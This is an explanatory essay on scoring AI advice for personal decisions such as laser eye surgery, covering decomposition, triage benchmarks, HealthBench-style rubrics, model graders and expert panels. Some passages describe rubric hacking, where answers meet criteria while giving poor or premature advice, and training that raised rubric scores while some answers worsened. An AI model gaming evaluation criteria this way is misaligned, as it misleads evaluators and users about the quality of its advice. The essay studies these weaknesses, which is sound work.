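The model that answers directly should also make the best use of its extra tokens, whether by thinking for longer or by answering seven times and taking a vote. When Pandit and colleagues had a small model grade mathematical steps, longer reasoning helped much more than voting, so a split system that beats voting might still lose to longer reasoning.

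Two systems that use the same number of tokens can take different amounts of time. In the surgery tree, four of the six sub-questions can be answered at the same time, followed by the personal rates (c) and then the conclusion (f). If each takes a minute, the split system does six minutes of work in three minutes. It could beat a direct answer that gets three minutes but lose to one that gets six.

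Splitting itself uses extra tokens, because each worker needs background. Giving a 1,000-token description of the person to six workers uses 6,000 tokens instead of 1,000. A shorter description uses fewer tokens, but it may leave out the night driving that made glare so important for the lorry driver.

The experiment by Jiang and colleagues allows a rough version of this comparison, although its advisers argued over whole answers instead of splitting the question. On the questions where the advisers disagreed, the better adviser of each pair got 65% right on average by answering alone, compared with 62% for the best procedure. The procedure also used more computation, because it started from the advisers' own answers and then added up to five rounds of discussion. The result depended on the pair. The procedure scored 68% to the better adviser's 65% with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but 57%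 to the better adviser's 64% with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

Other results also suggest that extra structure can add little. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate, and that the rebuttals after it made no measurable difference. When Carro and colleagues increased panels of model judges from three to seven, accuracy didn't change significantly. None of these experiments split a medical question into parts, so they are only indirect evidence about the surgery tree, but they make it risky to assume that a more elaborate system is better.

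### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, who researches how to make AI systems do what people want, argued in 2022 that people are bad at splitting problems and that anyone who has worked in a company should know it. He was deliberately overstating his view, but he cited an experiment in which Ought had people solve mathematical programming puzzles in a relay. Each person worked for a few minutes, then left notes in a shared document for the next. Wentworth, relaying a participant's account, said people spent their turns catching up and repeating one another's work until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone.

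His other examples are closer to personal decisions. A business owner knows what they want from a contract, and a lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects the two to write a worse contract than an owner who also knows the law. Someone taking out a mortgage understands their own life but not mortgages, and even a well-meaning salesperson may not find them the right one. Both cases are difficult because neither side knows which parts of its knowledge would matter to the other.

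One reply from critics is that groups plainly achieve things that individuals can't, and that large companies wouldn't exist if dividing work didn't work. Wentworth accepts that some problems split well, as assembly lines show, but he claims that many don't, and that a method meant for every kind of problem fails if even one part of a problem can't be split. This is a serious objection to using delegation for everything, but a weaker one to using it for a decision about eye surgery, where clinics answer most of the sub-questions every day.

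Another reply is that copies of one AI model, unlike employees, have no careers to protect, and once someone has found a good way for them to cooperate, every copy can use it. Wentworth answers that small start-ups where everyone wants the same thing still have trouble coordinating. He also worries that in a very large tree, the catchiest messages will get passed upwards, whether or not they are true. A tree with six sub-questions gives little opportunity for this.

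The relay may also have been an unusually hard test. One critic had predicted that it would fail, and thought half-hour turns would have gone much better. The relay also divided the time rather than the question, so each person inherited the whole puzzle along with someone else's half-finished thoughts. By contrast, a worker who is asked "What does the operation cost over ten years?" has a complete question to answer.

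Another reply is that checking a divided argument is easier than producing one, and that a capable AI could search through many ways of dividing an argument until it found one that people can follow. This may be right, and equal-budget comparisons could test it. But it doesn't resolve the mortgage example, because however well a model divides the question, it can't include a fact about the person's life that nobody has mentioned.

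### From stand-in questions to the surgery question

An evaluator could build stand-ins for most of the surgery tree:

| Sub-question | Possible stand-in | Source of the known answer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Options | List the options for a past patient | The surgeon's own list |
| (b) General rates | Find the complication rate in a trial the judge can't see | The trial report |
| (c) Rates for this person | Estimate the risk for each of many past patients | Their medical records |
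| (d) Costs over ten years | Estimate the costs for people who chose ten years ago | Their bills |
| (e) Glasses against risk | None | Only the person knows |
| (f) Conclusion | Choose an option when the amounts are given | The toy formula, *G* greater than *pS* + *K* |

For (c), the evaluator needs a large group of patients. Among those whose risk the system estimates at 2%, about two in every hundred should develop lasting symptoms. For (f), the stand-in tests only the arithmetic, because the experimenter has already specified how much the person minds wearing glasses and fears the symptoms.

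Suppose the split system gets 85% of these questions right and a direct answer on the same budget gets 80%, with enough questions to rule out chance. That would be a good reason to prefer the split system for finding and combining facts about eye surgery, but a weaker reason to prefer it for a career change, where the facts are of a different kind and fewer of them are written down.

A good score on the stand-in questions is no reason to trust the system's handling of (e), because each stand-in has the same right answer whatever the judge cares about. Suppose two systems differ only in that one asks people how much they mind glasses and the other assumes that everyone minds equally. They would get the same score on every stand-in in the table, even though the second would give many people the wrong advice.

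The way experimenters choose their questions makes this unavoidable. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly and called unambiguous. This is sensible for scoring judges, but it excludes any question on which well-informed people would reasonably choose differently. Stand-ins also make the experts better informed about everything, whereas the person knows more about (e).

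### The ChatGPT Health triage dispute

The need for an answer key can also change the task itself, as a dispute over medical triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) showed in 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, for a total of 960 responses. The tool had to choose one of four letters, from A for staying at home to D for going to the emergency department now, after a single message and without asking questions. It rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were.

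OpenAI objected to the format. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes a member of its health team, who wrote that the errors on emergencies came from only two clinical scenarios. When OpenAI reran the cases and let the model reply naturally, the model asked for more context in over 80% of the worrying ones. Asking for context is better than giving a wrong letter, but it doesn't show that the patients would have gone to the emergency department.

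In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined where the 52% came from. Only four of the 60 cases had D as their single correct answer. Those four cases produced 64 responses, and the 52% is 33 of them. Of those 33, 28 came from a pair of cases about an asthma attack, and the other five came from a pair about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

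They then gave the original cases to six leading models, though not to ChatGPT Health itself, and varied the format. On the four emergencies, the share of answers rated too low was:

- 17% with the original wording and instructions
- 50% when the case was in a patient's words and the model answered freely
- 21% when the case was in a patient's words and the model had to give one letter

Free answers therefore looked much worse than forced ones, the opposite of what OpenAI's objection would suggest. The authors had argued in an earlier version that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but they now say this doesn't hold in general.

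The scoring seems to explain most of the result. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. Two of the six models also served as graders and had to turn this advice into a letter. They often chose C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In 60% of all the free answers, the advice depended on something the patient had yet to check or report.

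Requiring a model to answer with a letter can also make its advice look worse than it is. In a separate test with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency letter in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 of its free answers. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes a similar mismatch in the original test, where ChatGPT Health explained the danger of a patient's breathing problems and then advised them to wait. Such a mismatch could be a real failure, since a patient may act on the recommendation and skip the explanation. But a single percentage can't separate bad advice from good advice that didn't fit the lettered options.

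The answer key itself was open to question. A physician reviewed 15 of the free answers that were hardest to score and agreed with the key about the right level of urgency in only six.

The same format would work even less well for the surgery question. Suppose a test consists of one message describing someone's eyes and finances, and the only allowed answers are "surgery" and "glasses". The message leaves out how much the person minds glasses, so the best reply is probably to ask, but under this format asking isn't allowed and a lucky guess earns credit.

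Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing the patient's answers in advance and letting the model ask for them. In the surgery test, the model would learn how the patient feels about glasses only if it asked. The evaluator could see whether it asked, but would still have to decide which option the invented patient should choose.

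## Scoring advice with a decision-quality rubric

An evaluator can score advice without deciding which option the patient should choose. A rubric can award points for things any good answer would contain, such as accurate complication rates and a question about how much the patient minds wearing glasses. Two answers with opposite recommendations could then both get full marks. The hard part is deciding which items belong in the rubric and how much each should count.

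### What belongs on the list

Decision analysts have judged decisions separately from their outcomes since the 1960s, when the engineer Ronald Howard gave their field its name. Howard, James Matheson, Carl Spetzler and their colleagues came to describe a good decision by six elements, all of which someone can check at the moment of choosing:

- Frame: the person is clear about what they are deciding, and why.
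- Options: they have real alternatives to choose from.
- Information: they know the relevant facts and how uncertain those facts are.
- Values: they know what they want and what they would give up to get it.
- Reasoning: the choice follows from the options, information and values.
- Commitment: they are ready to act.

In the surgery tree, (a) covers options, (b) to (d) cover information, (e) covers values and (f) covers reasoning. No branch covers the frame or commitment. If someone's real complaint is that their glasses steam up at work, choosing between surgery and glasses may be the wrong decision to analyse. Someone who agrees that surgery is best but never books an examination hasn't really decided.

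In their book *Decision Quality* (2016), Spetzler, Hannah Winter and Jennifer Meyer compare the elements to links in a chain. Excellent information, for example, can't make up for ignoring what the person wants. Ought used the same weakest-link rule for its claim trees.

The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) are similar criteria for decision aids, the leaflets, videos and websites that help patients choose between treatments. Researchers, clinicians, patients and policymakers voted on the first set in 2006. A 2014 version has 44 criteria in three groups. To meet the first six and count as a decision aid, something must describe the condition, state the decision, list the options, give their advantages, give their disadvantages, and describe what it is like to live with the consequences. Ten more are meant to prevent aids from misleading patients, for example by requiring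 equal detail on advantages and disadvantages, citations, and a statement of who paid for the aid. The remaining 28 are indicators of quality.

An aid can meet the minimum standard without asking patients which advantages and disadvantages matter most to them, because that criterion is in the last group. Decision analysts would count that omission as a missing link. IPDAS also applies only to the aid, so finding out whether patients understood it takes separate questionnaires.

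### A rubric for the surgery question

Suppose someone writes: "I'm 44, short-sighted and tired of glasses. I drive a lorry at night. Should I have laser eye surgery?" The rubric below combines the six elements with two ideas from IPDAS: describing the options in equal detail and explaining what the consequences are like to experience. The last three criteria describe faults and carry negative points.

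Answer A has twelve headings. It covers contact lenses and waiting, the advantages and drawbacks of each option, the 1% rate of lasting symptoms, the extra $1,000 over ten years, reading glasses, glare on night drives and how to book an examination. It also covers the history of the procedure and the anatomy of the cornea. It concludes that this person should go ahead because most people are pleased with the operation.

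Answer B is five sentences long. It includes the same 1% and $1,000 figures and the point that glare around headlights would affect the person every working night. Its advice is to book an examination if they would accept that risk to be free of glasses, and otherwise to keep the glasses. It ends with a question about which is closer to how they feel.

| Element | Criterion | Points | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
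| Frame | Makes clear that the operation is optional and can wait | +3 | 3 | 0 |
| Options | Mentions another option, such as contact lenses | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| Options | Gives advantages and drawbacks in equal detail | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| Information | Gives the rate of lasting symptoms and the cost correctly | +7 | 7 | 7 |
| Information | Says the person will probably need reading glasses soon anyway | +6 | 6 | 0 |
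| Information | Explains what glare would mean for a night driver | +6 | 6 | 6 |
| Values | Asks how the person weighs glasses against the risk | +8 | 0 | 8 |
| Reasoning | Shows how the choice depends on the facts and the person's reply | +7 | 0 | 7 |
| Commitment | Gives a next step | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| Values | Recommends an option without knowing how the person weighs them | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Information | Invents a fact or figure | −8 | 0 | 0 |
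| Reasoning | Includes a lot of material that doesn't bear on the choice | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| | Total, out of 48 | | 24 (50%) | 31 (65%) |

B wins only because of the negative points. Without them, A would have 33 points, or 69%, and B would still have 31. The result depends just as much on the weights. If the two values criteria were worth half as many points, both answers would score 61%. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides how much it matters that an answer consults the person, and medical knowledge can't settle that question.

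Both answers fail under the chain rule because A scores nothing for values and B scores nothing for options. Failing B seems harsh but fair, because someone who reads only B may never think of contact lenses.

### How HealthBench works

OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, applies the same kind of scoring on a large scale. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, most of them written by models, and the test is to write the next reply. A group of 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for these replies, with a median of 11 per conversation. If *pⱼ* is the number of points for criterion *j*, and *rⱼ* is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one reply is:

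score = (sum of *rⱼpⱼ* over all criteria) ÷ (sum of *pⱼ* over the criteria with positive points)

A bad reply can score below zero, though a model's average can't. The surgery scores above follow the same formula.

The guide to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the test that anyone can run, gives an example in which a woman with diabetes who is afraid of needles asks about starting insulin. Four criteria are worth 22 points in total, including 7 for safety monitoring and 6 for addressing her fear. Two more subtract points for faults, 8 for making up clinical information and 2 for being too technical. The sample reply meets all four positive criteria and avoids both faults, so it gets 100%. By the same formula, a reply that did everything right but also made up clinical information would still get 14 of 22 points, or 64%, because points for good content can offset the penalty for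 a dangerous error.

HealthBench also sorts its criteria by type. According to Inspect Evals, 39% are about completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% communication and 4% following instructions. Completeness and accuracy make up nearly three quarters of the criteria, and of the six elements, they mainly concern information. Individual criteria can concern what the patient wants, as the one about needles does, but there is no separate category for values.

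Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 13%. Those helped by models from April 2025 scored 48%, and the models alone scored 49%. These scores don't show that physicians without AI give advice a quarter as good, because a busy doctor may answer in a few sentences, which can't meet many of 11 criteria.

### Models as graders

Physicians can't grade every reply by hand, so a model, GPT-4.1, does it. The model receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and grades whether the reply meets that criterion. This resembles factored evaluation, except that each check covers the whole reply.

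OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of physicians using a measure called macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall, which Ought used to score its claim trees, into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here the physicians' verdicts count as correct, so a wrong "met" lowers precision and a missed "met" lowers recall. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 for "met" verdicts and the F1 for "not met" verdicts.

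GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709. A grader could get that score on 100 verdicts if, for example, physicians judged that the reply met the criterion in 70 cases and didn't in 30, and the grader agreed with them on 59 of the 70 and 17 of the 30. Its F1 would be 0.83 for "met" and 0.59 for "not met", which averages to 0.709. It would agree with the physicians 76% of the time but miss 13 of the 30 failures. A grader that marked every reply "met" would be right 70% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.41 because its F1 for "not met" would be zero. The physicians also disagreed with one another, which limits how well any grader could do.

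Newer graders have scored higher, though on different material. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 criteria each. Two groups of physicians agreed with each other at an average macro-F1 of 0.77. GPT-5.1 scored 0.76 against the physicians, and a much smaller model trained on physicians' verdicts scored 0.83. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.93 for its grader and 0.90 for individual physicians, but it tested the grader on only one model's answers.

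A grader can be too strict or too lenient and still rank systems sensibly. GPT-5.1 marked 37% of the criteria in ClinConsensus as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51% and 54%. Yet GPT-5.1 and the smaller grader agreed on four of the top five models.

HealthBench scores also depend on the grader. When Inspect Evals graded with the cheaper GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.51 instead of the 0.60 that OpenAI reported, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.22 instead of 0.16. The o3 comparison used only 250 of the conversations, but the gap is too large to be sampling error alone. The cheaper grader seems to have made good and bad models look more alike.

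Model graders do better on factual criteria than on criteria that require judgment. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) compared its grader's scores with experts' scores for advice on online privacy and security. The correlation was 0.96 for factual criteria and 0.78 for criteria about delivery, such as tone and relevance. Zhao and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 0.97 for checking clinical calculations and 0.85 for checking whether an answer had applied evidence correctly to the patient. The physicians in that study also disagreed most among themselves about the application of evidence, so a better model may not close the gap.

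### From HealthBench to moral and everyday advice

HealthBench no longer separates the leading models well. *InclusionMed* (November 2026), which combines several medical benchmarks into an index, left it out for that reason after running eight models on it, but kept its successor, HealthBench Professional. According to *MDIA* (2026), OpenAI selected the successor's 525 cases from 15,079 conversations that clinicians in 50 countries had with a model. *MDIA* points to a conflict of interest, since OpenAI sells some of the models that the benchmark tests. It also reports that in 22% of cases the clinician refines the question in a second message, but OpenAI's standard code sends the model only the last message. The model then answers without context that the criteria assume it has.

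Gemini 4 Argon has the highest overall score in the *InclusionMed* index, at 49.1 out of 100, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both score 48.9. The index includes tasks such as working with patient records, so it isn't a score for advice. On HealthBench Professional, the top ten models all did better at communicating with patients than at clinical decision-making.

The switch to HealthBench Professional matters for personal decisions because its questions come from clinicians, not from patients deciding what to do. *MoveBench* (2026), a rubric for sports and health coaching, points out another gap: most health benchmarks test models as sources of information rather than as advisers who make a personal plan and keep adjusting it.

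*MoReBench* (2025) is closer to personal advice than HealthBench, and its rubric covers reasoning much more directly. It has 1,000 moral dilemmas, and in 59% of them the model advises a person, for example on whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria with weights from −3 to +3. The largest group of criteria, 39%, is about identifying the relevant considerations, and another 24% is about weighing them against one another.

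*MoReBench* also reports a test that any rubric for personal decisions should have to pass. For each of 30 dilemmas, experts wrote two high-quality pieces of reasoning that reached opposite conclusions. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that chance could easily explain. Thirty cases can't rule out a bias of a few points, but the rubric clearly wasn't just rewarding a particular conclusion. Adding a single criterion such as "recommends against surgery" to the surgery rubric would make it do so.

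Moral dilemmas differ from most personal decisions because they are largely about what someone owes to other people, while a choice such as surgery or glasses is about what suits one person. HelpBench covers ordinary practical questions, 450 of them based on Reddit posts, such as how to recover an account or whether an email is a scam. But if a post also asked for relationship advice, Meiklejohn and colleagues wrote no criteria for that part, so what models said about it did not affect their scores. This made the rubric easier to agree on, but it left out the part of the question that depended most on the person's values.

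The table gives recent scores for these rubrics. They aren't comparable with one another, because the criteria and the graders differ.

| Rubric | Questions | Recent scores |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 health conversations | GPT-5.1 and o3: about 50% with a cheaper grader |
| ClinConsensus | 2,500 Chinese medical cases | 11 models: 40% to 52% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 852 cases with a stated question | 10 models: 29% to 66% |
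| Zhao and colleagues | 365 laboratory reports with no stated question | 10 models: 18% to 45% |
| *MoReBench* | 500 public moral dilemmas | 13 models: 63% to 75% |
| HelpBench | 450 privacy and security questions | 18 models: 82% on average |

Average scores can hide bad answers. In HelpBench, one answer in ten scored below 65%, and some of these contained harmful advice. HelpBench's scoring is also generous, because an answer earns points for every fault it avoids. For a question about why a Tor bridge, a private entry point to an anonymity network, hides someone's use of the network, three factual criteria are worth 13 points and two possible errors are worth 8. A blank answer makes neither error, so it would get 8 of the 21 factual points, or 38%, whereas it would get zero under HealthBench's formula.

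### Why long answers score well

Answer A in the surgery example nearly won by covering everything, and the same effect may partly explain a much-quoted result in medical AI. Brodeur and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that an AI model scored 89% on a set of patient-management cases, compared with 34% for physicians. In a letter to the journal, reprinted as *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd objects that the rubric mostly adds up points for items included. One question, about unexplained weight loss, offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts none for unnecessary or wrong tests. A scan of the abdomen earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food.

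Another scale in the same paper has a similar weakness. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, a bowel condition, the model proposed consultations with four kinds of specialist and more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy. Graders rated the plan "helpful", one step below the top mark, although a real patient would have had to go through all those tests.

allenlimd also notes that the model's lead was largest where the scoring favoured long lists, and small or absent where it required focused judgment. This fits the explanation, but the experiments differed in other ways too. In five of the six, the physicians' scores came from earlier studies with different cases or graders.

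Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of length by asking two models for concise, ordinary or detailed answers to the same 406 cases. Scores rose by about 5.8 percentage points for every 1,000 characters. One model's typical answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900, which at that rate adds about 8 points. Some of this increase may be deserved, because a detailed answer can contain more useful advice. The experiment can't separate useful detail from padding, and a rubric without a criterion for padding can't either.

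The usual fix is to adjust scores for length. When Zhao and colleagues did this for ten models, the ranking on laboratory reports stayed the same, but a different model came second on the other cases. HealthBench Professional also adjusts its scores for length.

The harder version of *MoReBench* corrects for length much more crudely, multiplying a model's average score by 1,000 and dividing by the average length of its answers in characters. A model that met every criterion in 2,000 characters would drop from 100 to 50, while one that scored 50 in 500 characters would rise to 100. The second model would rank higher despite leaving out half of what the experts wanted. For a decision about surgery, penalizing irrelevant material directly seems better than penalizing length, since one extra sentence about glare could be the most important in the answer.

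### Passing every criterion with a poor answer

Suppose a third answer to the lorry driver, C, contains all the information in A but no padding. In the middle is the question "How do you feel about glasses compared with the risk?" The next sentence recommends surgery as the best choice, given the facts and the driver's own preferences. A grader using the surgery rubric could give C all 48 points because it includes a question about values and a recommendation presented as depending on them, even though the recommendation comes before the driver can reply.

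Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this rubric hacking in *Many Voices, One Reward*. Their example is a request to analyse the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. A model-written rubric for this request gave points for listing all the companies and describing each one's strategy, so an answer with brief, confident summaries of one company after another scores well. A better answer would say that the request is impractical and suggest how to narrow it, but no criterion covered that.

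To fix this, they have the model write criteria from five points of view: a user, an expert in the subject, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. The combined rubric picked the best of several answers 3 to 16 percentage points more often than rubrics from other automatic methods. More points of view should catch more omissions. For the surgery question, though, a model writing as a user still has no information about how this particular user feels about glasses.

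The clearest evidence on what rubrics miss comes from science. In *Into the Unknown* (October 2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues had AI agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Nobody had done the follow-up work, so there was no answer key. For each original paper, a scientist who had worked on it set out in advance what a follow-up must achieve, and the researchers turned this into a rubric. None of the agents' 135 papers met every condition.

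The scientists then read some of these papers without knowing which agent had written them. The researchers split their comments into separate criticisms and checked whether the rubric addressed each one, and whether the grader had reached the same verdict:

| What the scientists judged | Criticisms | Addressed by the rubric | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met the stated goal | 41 | 41 | 41 |
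| Its main weaknesses | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Its scientific quality and impact | 73 | 55 | 35 |

Agreement, averaged over papers and counting only the points that the rubric addressed, fell from 100% on the stated goal to 80% and then 69%. The rubric reproduced fewer than half of the criticisms about quality when the points it missed are also counted. The 100% figure probably makes the rubric look a little better than it is, since it is easy to agree about papers that fall well short.

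One of the disagreements closely resembles answer C. A scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. Two criteria covered this, and the grader judged that the paper met both because it discussed the earlier work at length. The grader missed that this discussion played no part in the argument. Similarly, advice can mention that someone hates wearing glasses without the recommendation depending on it. To detect that, an evaluator would have to change what the person said and see whether the advice changes.

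Poorly written criteria can also give good answers low scores. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this happened in MoReBench. Many of its criteria combine several demands or require a point to be made in one particular way, although the instructions told the experts to avoid both. For the surgery question, such a criterion might be "honestly explains the risk of glare and how it affects the overall decision", which an answer could fail in three ways. Zhu and Lazar had two models reword the 44% of criteria that were too specific, and the average score of 13 models rose from 71 to 89.

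The new scores may not be more accurate. The models that reworded the criteria were among those tested, although every model's score rose by a similar amount. The reworded rubric also hardly separates the models. Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90. Either the small model reasons about moral dilemmas almost as well as the large one, or the easier criteria no longer measure the difference.

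Another result from Zhu and Lazar makes the second explanation more likely. When they asked models to write rubrics instead of answers, the models covered 81% to 89% of the experts' points, and even a model with only 3 billion parameters covered 81%. Listing the considerations is evidently easy, but weighing them is harder, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that rubrics don't test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations before it.

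### Training on rubrics

These weaknesses matter more in training. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes a healthcare model whose developers trained it to include points its HealthBench answers had been leaving out. Its average score rose from 0.50 to 0.60 on HealthBench Professional and from 0.22 to 0.33 on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations. But some answers got much worse, with scores on the affected cases falling by 0.25 on Professional and 0.51 on Hard. The developers undid the training despite the higher averages.

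The developers then removed from the training examples boilerplate that looked like a medical chart template, added clearer examples and trained for less time. This raised the averages further, to 0.63 and 0.37, and the finished model scored 0.66 on HealthBench Professional. They noticed the problem because they looked at individual cases as well as the average. They could still find only the failures that the rubric picked up, so a model that had learned to write answers like C would have looked like a success.

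Fu and colleagues trained a small model on their five-role rubrics, and it scored 3.4 points higher on HealthBench Hard than the same model trained on single-role rubrics. This is a better test than scoring the model on its own training rubric, because physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, and both sets may reward thorough answers.

Two other repairs change how the points add up. Zhao and colleagues give an answer no points if it contains a serious safety error, such as altering a test result. In the insulin example, the reply that made up clinical information would drop from 64% to zero. This rule suits errors that could hurt someone no matter what else the answer says. For the surgery question, a false complication rate would be a good candidate.

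Zheng, Li and colleagues instead require a minimum amount of coverage. If an answer meets *s* of the 30 criteria, it scores:

max(0, *s* − 9) ÷ 21

An answer that meets nine of the 30 criteria scores zero, one that meets ten scores 5%, and one that meets all 30 scores 100%. This minimum lowers the score of the best model, GPT-5.2, from 52% to 33%. It is meant to prevent answers from passing on disclaimers alone, because models met 60% of the general criteria, such as including a disclaimer, but only 39% of those specific to the case.

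The researchers chose the threshold of ten by having physicians answer 285 of the cases and other physicians grade the answers. The answers met 10.2 criteria on average, but the median was nine, so at least half of them would have scored zero.

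## Agreement with a panel of experts

Experts decide what belongs on a rubric, but an evaluator can also ask them directly what the person should do and score a system by how often its advice matches theirs. One expert's opinion is a weak standard because another expert might say the opposite, so evaluators usually ask a panel. They then need a rule for combining the panel's opinions into one verdict, and some evidence that another panel would have reached the same one.

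### The RAND/UCLA method

One of the best-studied procedures comes from medicine. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed it in the 1980s to measure how often doctors operate on people who don't need it and fail to operate on people who do. Clinical trials rarely cover every kind of patient a doctor sees, so the method uses experts' judgment to fill the gaps. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, describe the steps:

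1. Researchers review the evidence and write a list of scenarios, each describing one kind of patient in detail. Past lists have had between about 200 and more than 3,000 scenarios.
2. They choose a panel of 7 to 15 experts, often from names that medical societies put forward.
3. Each member rates every scenario alone, from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms), ignoring cost.
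4. The panel meets for a day or two. Members see their own ratings next to the spread of everyone's, discuss the differences, and rate each scenario again individually.
5. Researchers take the median of the new ratings. A median of 7 to 9 makes the operation "appropriate" for that kind of patient, 4 to 6 "uncertain", and 1 to 3 "inappropriate".

As an exception to the last step, a scenario counts as uncertain whatever its median if at least three members of a nine-person panel rate it 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. The discussion is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from disagreement caused by tiredness or misreading, and nobody pushes the members towards consensus.

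Suppose nine eye specialists rate laser surgery for a 44-year-old with stable short-sightedness. Their first ratings are 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8. The median is 6, with three ratings at the low end and four at the high end, so the operation is classed as uncertain. At the meeting, the three low raters explain that they had pictured someone with dry eyes. The panel adds "no dry eyes" to the scenario and rates it again, giving 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8. The median is now 7 and no ratings are at the low end, so the operation is classed as appropriate.

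The verdict depends heavily on who sits on the panel. Fitch and colleagues report that specialists who perform a procedure rate it highest, followed by doctors in related fields and then primary care doctors. A panel of only laser surgeons would probably approve the operation for more people than a mixed panel would. Their manual recommends mixed panels, but it also describes a Dutch panel on enlarged prostates that had only urologists, because general practitioners in the Netherlands don't choose between the treatments.

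The rule for disagreement matters too. Researchers in Madrid proposed an alternative that looks at the range between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings. The panel disagrees if this range is wider than

2.35 + 1.5 × (distance between the middle of the range and 5)

In one of the manual's examples, six of twelve members gave ratings of 1 to 3 and the other six gave ratings of 6 to 8, but only two of those were 7 or higher. This doesn't count as disagreement under the usual rule, which requires four ratings at each end for a panel of this size. It does under the Madrid rule, because the range of 3.7 exceeds the limit of 3.63. In another example, eight members gave low ratings and four gave a 7 or an 8, which counts as disagreement under the usual rule but not under the Madrid rule.

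Panels can also contradict themselves, for example by approving a heart operation for someone with a normal stress test and rejecting it for an otherwise identical patient with an abnormal one. A Spanish panel on heart procedures rated about 2,000 scenarios, and researchers found 90 possible inconsistencies in the ratings. When the panel met again, it changed some of these ratings, almost always in favour of operating.

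### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest way to compare two experts, or two panels, is to count how often they agree. This can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two doctors grade the same 100 answers. Each accepts 80 of them, and they give the same verdict on 80. If both had picked their 80 at random, they would both accept about 64 answers (0.8 × 0.8) and both reject about 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so they would still agree on about 68.

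Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. If *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance, then:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) ÷ (1 − *pₑ*)

For the two doctors, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. Their agreement is a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect. If each had accepted 50 answers and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. By a common convention, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and anything above 0.80 is almost perfect.

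Other measures define chance agreement differently, and the choice of measure can change the conclusion. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 2,756 cases on online medical forums. Its standard is the advice that verified physicians gave there, which a model turns into criteria. Two other physicians checked 292 of these criteria, and one accepted 96% and the other 91%. The paper reports their agreement as 0.89 on Gwet's AC1, which is almost perfect by the usual convention.

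AC1 takes chance agreement to be 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share accepted. When most verdicts are the same, this is much lower than kappa's chance agreement. In the example with 100 answers it is 32% instead of 68%, so AC1 is 0.71 where kappa is 0.375. The published figures from *LiveMedBench* imply that its two physicians agreed on about 90% of the criteria, which would give a kappa of about 0.2. Both accepted most of the criteria. One rejected 12 and the other 26, but they seem to have rejected only about five of the same ones.

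### Would another panel say the same?

The most direct test of the RAND/UCLA method is to run it several times. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues did this in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures* (1998). They set up three nine-member panels for coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart, and three more for hysterectomy. They drew the members at random from the same lists of nominees, and the three panels for each procedure rated the same scenarios. The revascularisation panels also judged whether treatment was necessary, meaning that it would be wrong not to offer it.

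| Procedure | Verdict | Agreement between panels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary revascularisation | Inappropriate or not | 94% to 96% | 0.52 |
| Coronary revascularisation | Necessary or not | 92% to 93% | 0.83 |
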